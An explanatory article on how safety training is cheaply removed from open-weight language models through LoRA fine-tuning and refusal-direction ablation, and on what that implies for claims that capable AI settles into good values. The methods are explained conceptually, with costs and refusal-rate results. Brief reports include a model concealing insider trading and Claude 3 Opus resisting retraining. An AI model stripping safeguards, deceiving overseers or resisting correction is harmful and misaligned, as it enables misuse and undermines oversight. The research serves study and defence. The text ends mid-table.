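# Cheap removal of safety training from open-weight models and the claim that capable AI settles into good values

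## Open-weight models, safety training and how it is removed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters its developer has published, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Developers usually train such models to decline requests for help with weapons, crime or abuse. Anyone who has the parameters can cheaply undo that training, leaving a model that answers almost anything and keeps most of its abilities. The low cost of removal makes misuse easier. It also bears on a more philosophical dispute about whether AI systems tend to arrive at good values and keep them as they grow more capable.

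### What publishing the weights allows

A language model is a neural network. It takes in text as numbers, transforms them through layers of simple processing units, and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. The model's parameters, or weights, are the strengths of the connections between the units. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce errors in the model's output. The model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry is stored in these billions of numbers, and so is its behavior, including any refusal to explain how to make a bomb. No separate line of code forbids such instructions, so a person who can edit the weights can in principle change the model's behavior as well as its knowledge.

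A company that keeps its weights private has defences besides training. It can filter what goes into the model and what comes out, watch for abuse, ban customers and withdraw a model that turns out badly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that most of these defences are lost once the weights are published. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, nobody sees what they ask it, and the developer cannot recall it. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site where people share models.

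Openness also has large benefits, which Casper and colleagues take seriously. It spreads control over the technology and lets independent researchers study models that are close to the best. Nearly everything known about how refusals work inside a model comes from experiments on open-weight models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the most capable open models are six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, so people will probably be able to do to stronger open models next year what they can do to open models today.

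### The stages of training

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains the network on an immense amount of text to predict what comes next. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It produces a "base model", which has most of the knowledge that the final product will have but is not yet an assistant. A base model may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are plausible continuations of the text.

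Instruction training teaches the base model to answer requests. Developers train it on example requests paired with good replies, then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and a scoring process rewards the better ones. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

Safety training uses much the same techniques, but developers choose examples and rewards that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, accept harmless ones and behave well in general. In practice they mix it with instruction training, and the two together are called "post-training".

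Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the proportions most clearly because the institute published the training data and intermediate versions along with the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, or roughly $2.75 million at rental prices. Pretraining on about 5.5 trillion tokens and two shorter stages after it took 47 of those days. Post-training took the other nine, and much of it went to mathematics, coding, following instructions and ordinary conversation, so safety training can only have taken part of that time. These proportions help explain why many researchers picture refusal as a thin layer on top of a large body of knowledge, though training time is a poor measure of how deeply a model has learned something.

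### Two ways of removing refusals

One way to remove safety training is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. If the examples show an assistant complying with requests that the model would have refused, the model starts complying too, even with requests that were not in the examples. Fine-tuning for innocent purposes can also weaken refusals, though less reliably.

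Changing all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) devised for ordinary customisation in *LoRA*, avoids most of that memory use. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on beside them. A network's weights are stored in large tables, and the add-on corrects a table using two narrow strips of numbers that multiply together to give a full-size table. In GPT-3, the largest model that Hu and colleagues tried, a square table 12,288 numbers on a side holds about 151 million entries. Two strips of that length, each two numbers wide, hold about 49,000, and Hu and colleagues found that a correction this simple could be enough to teach the model a new task. Over the whole model, the method cut trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and performed as well as full fine-tuning or better. The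 user can then add the correction into the original weights, and the model runs as fast as before. Using this technique to strip the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model cost less than $200, according to earlier work cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

The other way to remove safety training involves no further training. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the activations produced by harmful and harmless requests. In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction that largely governed whether the model refused. When they erased the component of the activations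 along that direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added the direction to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. For example, one model, when asked for the benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous.

Erasing a component in this way is called ablation. Permanently editing the weights has the same effect as intervening each time the model runs. Hobbyists call the result an "abliterated" model. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in the spring of 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and they now outnumber models stripped by other methods. Below, "stripped model" means a model whose safety training has been removed by either method.

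### Measuring removal

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Researchers often compute it by searching each reply for stock phrases of apology. This is quick and detects the formulaic refusals that safety training tends to produce, but a reply without an apology may still be gibberish, evasive or wrong. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a second score, using another language model trained to recognise harmful content to classify each reply as safe or unsafe.

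Work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying without changing its weights, shows how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic defeated GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. The model did reply, but its replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Souly and colleagues then had five people rate 1,361 replies from 0 to 1 for how far they gave the help requested, and compared these ratings with those of automatic scorers. Phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreak methods correlated negatively (−0.39) with the ranking from human ratings.

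Their own scorer multiplies willingness by quality:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A judging model marks whether the reply is a refusal and grades how specific and how convincing it is, each from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does a compliant reply with no content. Otherwise the score is the average of the two grades, so a reply with grades of 0.5 and 1 scores 0.75. This scorer differed from the human ratings by only 0.01 on average. However, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of evaluator can change the conclusion about whether an attack worked, and that evaluators that mistake useless answers for harmful ones inflate the success rate.

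Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that disguise a request also make models answer less well. A model whose safety training has been removed doesn't need the disguise. Their comparison included a version of the open model Mixtral whose safety training someone had already removed, and it often gave harmful answers of high quality. The gap between compliance and competence therefore depends on the method, and can be measured by testing the same abilities before and after removal.

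Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did this with separate tests for compliance with dangerous requests, knowledge of subjects relevant to biological weapons, and the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions. The knowledge test was multiple choice, and they took the option the model gave the highest probability, so even a model inclined to refuse yielded an answer. Among Llama 3 models, compliance was typically below 5% before safety training was removed and rose to as much as 95% afterwards. Knowledge hardly changed, so multiple-choice scores alone would not have shown that fine-tuning made the trivia answers worse. A judging model rated those answers 10 to 30 percentage points lower after fine-tuning, with smaller losses in the larger models. Ablation left their quality about the same.

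To estimate how dangerous a model is, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the share of knowledge questions it answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. A model that gets 80% of the questions right and complies with 5% of the requests scores 0.04, and the same model at 95% compliance scores 0.76. They acknowledge that this score is a proxy. The knowledge questions are harmless, and a model that can pick the right answer from four may still be unable to guide anyone through a long and difficult task.

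### Refusing, recognising harm and caring about harm

Refusing is a behaviour, the act of declining a request. Recognising harm means representing it, so that the model's internal state, or its answer to a direct question, distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Caring about harm is harder to define. It would mean that the prospect of harm affects what the model does across many situations, including those in which nobody has made a forbidden request. A model that cared might warn a user of a danger, choose a safer way to finish a task, or give a cruel plan worse marks than a kind one. People often show one of these three without the others. A poisoner, for example, recognises that arsenic kills but neither cares about the harm nor refuses to cause it.

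Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate processes in models. In three open chat models of seven or eight billion parameters, they found one direction in the activations that tracked whether a request was harmful and another that tracked whether the model would refuse. To check that the directions did different jobs, they asked the models whether a given request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so that judging a request harmful called for an agreeable word and judging it harmless called for a word that sounds like refusal. When they pushed the activations for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, the answer tended to flip from "No" to "Certainly", whereas pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

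They then fine-tuned the models to comply with harmful requests. The models complied, but their internal signal that a request was harmful stayed almost unchanged, regardless of how many fine-tuning examples were used within the range tested.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found a similar result from ablation in the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the only model where he tested it. Because the Allen Institute had released intermediate versions, he could follow the model's representation of moral content through training. It had settled by the end of pretraining. The first step of post-training rotated it by about 40 degrees, and the later steps left it unchanged. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the base model. Ablating it reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero and changed the score for moral judgement by just 0.02.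 However, the model refused little to begin with, and refusal and moral judgement may be less separate in other models. In a Llama model, refusal appeared to draw on moral content much more broadly.

Neither experiment measured whether models care about harm. A representation of harm that survives fine-tuning could influence the model's other choices, or it could go unused. Anecdotes suggest that it goes unused. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told the reporters of the WXXI News story that some abliterated models respond to a plan to build a bomb with bubbly encouragement. But instruction training makes many assistants eager to please, and a model that had kept some concern about harm might still sound like that once it could no longer refuse. Telling these cases apart requires tests of what stripped models do when refusal is not the issue.

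### Intelligence, goals and the puzzle of cheap removal

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It concerns which combinations are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce.

One can therefore accept the thesis and still think that capable systems tend towards good values. On that view, good values are an attractor, a state that a system tends to reach through its own learning or reflection and then stay in, though those who hold the view disagree about what causes this. Models stripped of their safety training pose a problem for the view. If capable systems are drawn to good values, one would expect them to resist being pushed away from those values, yet a small fine-tuning run or a single edit to the weights easily removes the good behaviour. How much this counts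 against the view depends on whether the change removed the model's values or only its habit of refusing requests.

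## What it would mean for good values to be an attractor

In the mathematics of systems that change over time, an attractor is a state that a system moves towards from any starting point close enough to it, and returns to after a small disturbance. The starting points that lead there make up its basin of attraction. A marble in a bowl has an attractor at the bottom, and the basin ends at the rim. Anyone who calls good values an attractor therefore has to explain what process changes a system's values, and how close to good those values have to be at the start.

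### A toy model

Suppose that a single number, x, describes a system's values, with 1 standing for good values and −1 for bad ones, and that x changes according to the rule

dx/dt = x − x³

The left side is the rate at which x changes, so x rises when the right side is positive and falls when it is negative. It stays still where the rate is zero, at −1, 0 and 1. The resting point at 0 is unstable, like a marble balanced on a ridge, because x rises if it starts just above 0 and falls if it starts just below. Both 1 and −1 are attractors, and 0 is the border between their basins.

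If someone moves the system from 1 to 0.2 and lets go, its velocity is 0.2 − 0.008 = 0.192, and it climbs back to 1. If they move it to −0.2, its velocity is −0.192, and it ends up at −1. The return from 0.2 is slow at first, reaching only 0.32 after half a unit of time. The system needs about 3.5 units to reach 0.99, so an observer who looks too early could think it had settled somewhere new.

Unlike a single shove, a constant push F towards the bad side changes the rule to dx/dt = x − x³ − F. The pull back towards 1 is strongest at x = 1/√3, or about 0.58, where it equals 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Under a push of 0.3, the system stays on the good side and settles at about 0.79. A push of 0.4 exceeds the strongest pull, so the good resting point vanishes and the system slides down to about −1.16. If the push stops then, the system moves to −1 and stays there, but if it stops before the system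 has crossed 0, the system returns to 1.

Displacing a system and then releasing it tests how wide the basin of attraction is, while pushing steadily tests how strong the pull is. Leaving the system alone at various starting points tests whether there is an attractor at all, by showing where the system goes by itself. A system can have a wide basin and a weak pull, in which case a modest but persistent force will push it out of the basin.

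Fine-tuning pushes the model in much the same direction at every training step, whereas ablation is closer to a single displacement. After either one, the user normally saves the weights and runs the model without further training. The weights then stay fixed, so the model cannot drift back, whatever attractors its training may have had. Only more training, or reasoning the model does while it works, could move it.

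The toy model leaves out a lot, including the many dimensions of real values. Its equation would also look the same if the labels "good" and "bad" were swapped, and good values could be an attractor without being the only one. People who believe that good values attract capable systems therefore have to explain why, and they have offered at least four reasons.

### Finding moral truth by reasoning

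The most ambitious version of the claim is that a good enough reasoner will discover what is right and be moved to do it. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) presents this argument as the "motivating belief objection", according to which some true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them, and more intelligent agents have more true beliefs. A superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond human ability, must therefore have certain goals and cannot have certain others. If there are also moral facts to discover, as moral realism holds, those required goals could be the moral ones.

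Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on facts that motivate by themselves. He starts from Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. That goal leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips too flimsy to hold paper. Nobody can program all the answers in advance, so the system must learn what its goal is. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and any standard for judging a final goal seems to be the real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The system looks for the reading of its goal that best fits its other beliefs and aims, and it treats every part of the whole as open to revision.

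Petersen's argument reaches ethics through the question of what counts as the same agent. A coherent agent plans on behalf of its future selves. Software can run in several places at once and can split or merge, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor with the same goal. Petersen extends this backwards to the human designers, whose intentions help determine what the goal is. An AI built to make paperclips that considered those intentions would see that people wanted the clips to hold paper, which requires paper and people. The designers' goals are in turn not sharply separate from other people's, and Petersen suggests that seeking coherence among everyone's goals simply is ethical reasoning.

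He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, with an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly. The claim that an agent would adopt its designers' purposes has the least support. An agent that wants to achieve its goal has an obvious reason to care whether its successors share that goal, but no such reason to care what its designers intended.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill can serve any goal. A superintelligence therefore need not be good, even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because it might lack the faculty for grasping them or have another desire strong enough to override that motivation.

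Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* separates moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider that goal, but it would have no motive to change it, because doing so would mean fewer paperclips.

Dung also responds to an argument that combines moral realism with internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Both views are common among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey that he cites, 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. He replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalists will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong,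 but their view would not have prevented the killing.

Reflection might also lead an AI system to values other than the ones people hope for. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider arguments that human values lack justification because they were shaped by natural selection, which does not track moral truth. An AI system that starts out with human values could come across or construct such an argument and abandon some of those values. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the premises from the training data, since the premises are scattered throughout it and a capable system could rediscover them.

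Some of these changes might be improvements. Philosophers have used debunking arguments against favouring our own species, for instance. But Dale and Saad warn that a system that learned to reject such favouritism might also reject the special importance of friends and family. Reflection could thus be a powerful influence on a system's values and still lead it to settle on ones that few people would call good.

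This version requires more capability than the other three. The system must reason about ethics at least as well as people do, and its conclusions must be able to change its goals.

### Correcting one's own values

Roger Dearnaley, in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, accepts the orthogonality thesis but thinks it a poor guide to the systems people will actually build. He argues that an agent whose values start out somewhat wrong will help to correct them if it understands where its goals came from and cares enough about the people who made it. The agent needs to recognize that its goals may be wrong because fallible humans made them. It also needs to see that those humans would want its goals to match theirs as closely as possible, so any mismatch is a design flaw that ought to be corrected. Finally, it needs to be unselfish enough to put their wishes before its own. An agent with randomly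 chosen goals would almost certainly start outside this basin of attraction, but Dearnaley thinks no sane developer would set out to build one.

Paul Christiano developed a forerunner of this idea in his work on "corrigible" agents, which accept correction from a human overseer. Such an agent may know the overseer's preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like it to learn them better.

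Two of Dearnaley's conditions are facts about the world that an indifferent machine could learn, but the other two are commitments. A paperclip maximiser could agree that its makers had made a mistake and still carry on making paperclips. Dearnaley recognises this, and in a later, more detailed analysis he makes caring about what humans want a condition for being in the basin. He is less cautious about GPT-4, which he thinks may already be in the basin because it gave reassuring answers when he asked whether an AI should trust its own goals. Those answers show that the model knew the argument, but it could have known the argument without caring about the conclusion.

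The system needs less capability than it would to discover moral truth, but still a considerable amount. In the later analysis, Dearnaley expects it to be able to contribute to the hard scientific project of working out what people value and how to build that into a machine. It must also be willing to change its goals when its current goals give it reason not to.

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai, who has long written about philosophical problems in AI safety, questions whether the values an AI settles into would be good. Its overseers' own preferences may be distorted, for example because they give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, refuse to listen to arguments against their moral beliefs, or misjudge which new experiences are safe. A system that faithfully learned those preferences would preserve the distortion. For humans and AI together to end up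 with good values, there would have to be a broad basin around the right human values as well, and Wei Dai asks how anyone could tell whether one exists. Such a basin would also help systems that try to learn human values directly, which would weaken Christiano's case for preferring corrigible ones.

A commenter on the post guesses that the basin is thick along some dimensions and thin along others. If so, a small push in a thin direction could move a system out of the basin, even though it would recover from much larger pushes in other directions.

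### Learning goodness from text

In November 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, argued that good values are already an attractor for today's language models. In his view, a model learns what is good and bad during pretraining, because human writing is full of it, and a modest amount of later training pushes the model into being good. Each generation of models can then help supervise the next. This version of the claim is the easiest to test because it requires only the capability of present-day language models.

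Part of Garriga-Alonso's evidence is an experiment by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, in which a model playing a stock trader acted on an illegal tip and concealed it. The rate of this behaviour was nearly 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model was trying to do what it thought people wanted. That is a fair reading, but a model that does whatever its instructions encourage might equally have no settled values of its own.

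He already accepts the fact that the argument from cheap removal relies on. He writes that models are hard to make dishonest or evil by prompting, and that to do it "you have to fine-tune them". His attractor was never supposed to withstand retraining. When a reader asked about people who strip the safeguards from open models, he replied that defenders would have newer and better models. That addresses the danger from such people, but not what happens to the values of a stripped model.

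In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) makes a related argument about pretraining. Most writers write what their readers will find morally acceptable, so a language model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will produce something like "morally wrong". Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such systems, because they absorb knowledge and values together. But the likely continuation depends on context. If an assistant has complied with every earlier request and is then asked for a poison recipe, the likeliest continuation may be a recipe. Learning human values from text enables a model to imitate bad people as well as good ones.

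Simon Lermen replied to Garriga-Alonso, and the two later debated. Lermen's main objection is that good behaviour in weak systems is weak evidence of how powerful ones will behave. He argues that even if progress is gradual, AI systems will at some point be able to take control from people, and safety methods will then have to work on the first attempt. He also objects to using the kindest models as examples rather than the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

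Lermen doubts that the basin is broad. It is hard even to describe a goal that would lead an agent to welcome changes to that goal, or to accept being switched off. A fondness for people might not be enough either, if a very capable system found ways to satisfy it that left people without control. He gives the example of humans, who like dairy products and have bred cows to suit that liking.

Garriga-Alonso argues that if today's model is good and the next is only a little more intelligent, today's model can supervise the next one's training, and each later model can do the same for its successor. He admits that this process could be unstable. It also assumes that everyone who trains a model wants to preserve its good values, but people who remove safety training are deliberately undoing them. Lermen's threshold is a reason to distrust evidence from present models on either side, including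 evidence that their good behaviour is easy to remove.

### A character that reinforces itself

A fourth version arose from observations of Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. The pseudonymous researcher Janus suggested that the model's character had strengthened itself during training. The model tended to express concern for others and explain its good intentions, even in reasoning it had been told nobody would read. When training rewards a reply, it strengthens whatever inside the model produced that reply. If genuine concern helped produce it, the concern grows too and shapes the next reply. Janus thinks this mostly happened without the model planning it.

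The process needs a fairly consistent character and training on the model's own replies, but not much reasoning ability. It could reinforce a bad character in the same way, so it doesn't favor the good attractor over the bad one. It also has little chance to work in ordinary fine-tuning, because the model's character has no part in writing the examples.

The evidence is thin. Claude 3 Opus behaved unusually in some experiments, including one in which it tried to protect its values from retraining, but other explanations are possible, and outsiders cannot inspect how Anthropic trained it. Other models given similar training lacked the same tenacity, which suggests that such a character is at best uncommon.

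### The argument from cheap removal

Set out in steps, the argument against value attractors runs as follows:

1. If good values are an attractor for capable AI systems, a capable system that has good values will resist a small attempt to move it away from them, or will return to them afterwards.
2. Today's open-weight models are capable systems and, as released, have good values.
3. A small fine-tuning run or a single edit moves these models away from good values, and they neither resist nor return.
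4. Therefore, good values are not an attractor for capable AI systems.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. The toy model gives a reason to doubt the first, because a sustained force can overcome a real attractor and a system with frozen weights cannot return to one. The second is doubtful for any version of the claim that requires more reasoning ability than today's open models have. The third assumes that removing refusals removes good values, but a model can lose its refusals and keep much of what it learned about harm.

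The four versions expect different things of stripped models:

| Version | Expectation for today's models | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding moral truth | Removal is easy, because the models are not yet good enough at moral reasoning | A far more capable system reflects freely on its goals and keeps bad ones |
| Self-correction | Removal is easy if it destroys the model's concern for what people want, or if the model has no way to revise itself | A nearly aligned system gets the chance to correct its values and makes them worse |
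| Learning from text | Refusals go easily, but light training brings good behaviour back | Restoring good behaviour takes as much effort as teaching it from scratch |
| Self-reinforcing character | Removal is easy in most models and harder in those with a strong character | A model with such a character loses it as cheaply as any other |

The text-based version also suggests, less firmly, that a model stripped of its safety training will still favour good outcomes when nobody asks it for anything harmful. Researchers can check this by testing models' own preferences.

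### How far the evidence should move anyone

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on these expectations. If H is one version of the claim and E is the finding that removal is cheap, then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose someone initially thinks a version of the claim is as likely to be true as false, and that cheap removal has a probability of 0.95 if the version is false. If cheap removal has a probability of 0.9 when the version is true, observing it lowers the person's credence in the version from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.95), or about 0.49. If that probability is only 0.2, credence falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95), or about 0.17. Someone who began at 0.8 would end up at about 0.79 in the first case and 0.46 in the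 second.

A figure near 0.9 seems fair for moral discovery and for self-correction, as their defenders describe them. The figure of 0.2 suits a bolder claim, that today's models already hold good values firmly enough to withstand a cheap fine-tuning run. Garriga-Alonso does not make that claim, so the evidence also counts little against his version. But he wrote when models stripped of their safety training were already common, and a theory deserves less credit for allowing a known result than for predicting one. Petersen wrote in 2016, before chat models like today's existed, so he could not have restricted his claim to superintelligence to escape this evidence.

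Repeating the calculation for every stripped model would be a mistake. Two independent results with the less favourable numbers would lower credence from 0.5 to about 0.04, but the thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face are far from independent, since their makers applied much the same edit to models with much the same training. Another such model provides almost no new evidence. A different kind of test, such as observing where a stripped model drifts under further training, could raise or lower the estimate substantially.

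## Llama 2 and Llama 3: safety fine-tuning undone at low cost

The argument from cheap removal grew out of work on Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in July 2023. The largest chat version, with 70 billion parameters, was then the most capable open-weight model, and Meta had spent months training it to be helpful and safe. By the end of October, researchers had shown that they could undo the safety training at low cost.

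### The two removals

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the Llama 2-Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests. They used low-rank adaptation on one graphics processor and spent less than $200. Lermen later debated Garriga-Alonso about value attractors.

On a test of 783 harmful questions, the original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744, or 95%, and the stripped version refused five, or 0.6%. Adding 103 questions about copyright, which the fine-tuning examples had not covered, raised the stripped version's refusal rate to 1.9%. A person read all 886 replies to catch refusals that a search for stock phrases would miss. After the fine-tuning, the model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on HellaSwag,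 a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, went from 0.82 to 0.83. The results of Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that such scores are better evidence of retained knowledge than of fully retained skill.

Lermen and colleagues drew a conclusion about misuse rather than values, and urged developers to test what fine-tuning can do to a model before publishing its weights.

Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, repeated the exercise on Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models. Removing the safety training took five minutes and less than $0.50 for the model with 8 billion parameters, and 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the one with 70 billion. Scores on exam-style tests barely changed. The drop from $200 to $2.50 overstates the progress, because the earlier figure included the cost of producing training examples, which Volkov already had. But he reports that processor time also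 fell, from tens of hours in 2023 to minutes in 2024. The changes to the model fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies, so only one person has to do the work.

### What Meta spent

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, describes a far larger effort to train them. Meta collected more than 1.4 million human judgments of which of two replies was better. Over 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to provoke harmful replies, and Meta trained the models on what they found. After several rounds with the smallest model, each person found an average of 0.45 successful prompts per hour, down from 1.8. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a newsletter post written within days of the release, estimated that Meta paid about $8 million for the comparisons.

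Most of that money bought helpfulness. In one experiment, Meta trained on about 900,000 examples for helpfulness and 100,000 for safety. If a tenth of the $8 million went to safety, the cost was $800,000, or 4,000 times what Lermen and colleagues spent. (Volkov's remark that Meta hires hundreds of assessors cites a paper from 2023, so it gives no comparable figure for Llama 3.)

The ratio is weaker evidence of how deep the training went than it seems. Meta had to find out where the model failed and stop it from refusing innocent requests, whereas someone who only wants compliance can ignore both problems. Refusing obviously harmful requests was fairly easy to teach as well as to remove. The model generalised so well from a few thousand written demonstrations that Meta stopped collecting them and moved on to comparisons, which could teach subtler replies.

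### Refusal in the first few words

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose safety training lowers the probability of the opening from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, and the model seems safe, but anything that returns the opening to 0.5 also returns the whole answer to 0.45.

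Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training works largely like this, and called the result shallow alignment. They had a chat model and its base model read the same harmful answers, and at each position compared the probabilities that the two gave to the next token. Writing p for the chat model's probabilities and q for the base model's, the difference is

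D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token w. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the models agree. As an invented example, suppose the chat model gives 0.98 to a refusing word and 0.02 to a complying one, where the base model gives 0.3 and 0.7. Then D is about 1.09. If the two models later give 0.5 and 0.5 against 0.55 and 0.45, D is only 0.005. In both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

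The opening words of an answer also had a large effect on the rest of it. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with an apology and a refusal. The chat model almost never gave harmful answers on its own, but it did so 42% of the time when the researchers began its answers with the first five tokens of a harmful one.

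Two features of safety training help explain this. People who write example replies do not start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never generates the later part of a harmful answer, so the scoring process cannot penalise that part.

Shallow alignment also helps explain why fine-tuning removes safety training so quickly. Training changes a model most where its predictions are furthest off, and a chat model gives a very low probability to opening a reply to a harmful request with compliance. In one run on harmful examples, six weight updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the opening tokens changed most. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning, the final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. A company that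 fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could impose this penalty, but someone who has the weights can leave it out.

Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 to break off and refuse after a harmful opening. This cut harmful continuations from 42% to about 3%, and the model's refusals held up better under harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove the refusals, though in several cases less completely, so the opening words do not explain everything. Safety training can also affect more than the opening words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training examples roughly tripled how strongly safety training suppressed unsafe text over the whole answer.

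### A small change to the weights

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked for an explanation in the weights. They trained small models on an artificial language in which, as in English, whether a request is harmful depends on how its parts combine. For example, designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not.

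Safety training changes a table of weights from W to W + ΔW. Jain and colleagues found that ΔW acted mainly on harmful inputs and had almost no effect on harmless ones. It pushed the activations of harmful inputs in directions that W hardly used, so the two kinds of input formed separate clusters. The researchers then scaled the change by a factor α, making the table W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 mostly changed how the model handled harmful inputs, and raising it above 1 could make refusals more robust.

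Safety training had in effect added a detector to a model that otherwise worked much as before. This may be why low-rank adaptation, which can make only simple corrections, is enough to disable the detector. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with an artificial language, but tests on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B models supported several of the findings.

### When the fine-tuning is harmless

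In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how much harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. They trained two chat models on a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers, then counted the replies to harmful requests that a judging model gave the worst possible score. The share of such replies rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's paid service. Deliberate removal was more effective, as fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for less than $0.20.

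The accidental losses bear on whether good values are an attractor, because nobody was training the models to be harmful. Strong training towards harm might overcome an attractor, but the attractor should hold up better against training that has nothing to do with values.

A group from Microsoft Research, Oxford and other institutions replied that careless training causes much of the damage. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model on harmless data and varied such things as how far each update moves the weights and how many examples it draws on. They also tried keeping a running average of the weights, which holds the model closer to where it started. The share of unsafe replies fell sharply when the requests were direct, and much less when they were jailbreaks:

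| Fine-tuning data and test | Ordinary settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset, direct requests | 15.96% | 4.62% | 2.70% |
| Second dataset, direct requests | 18.46% | 8.08% | 3.08% |
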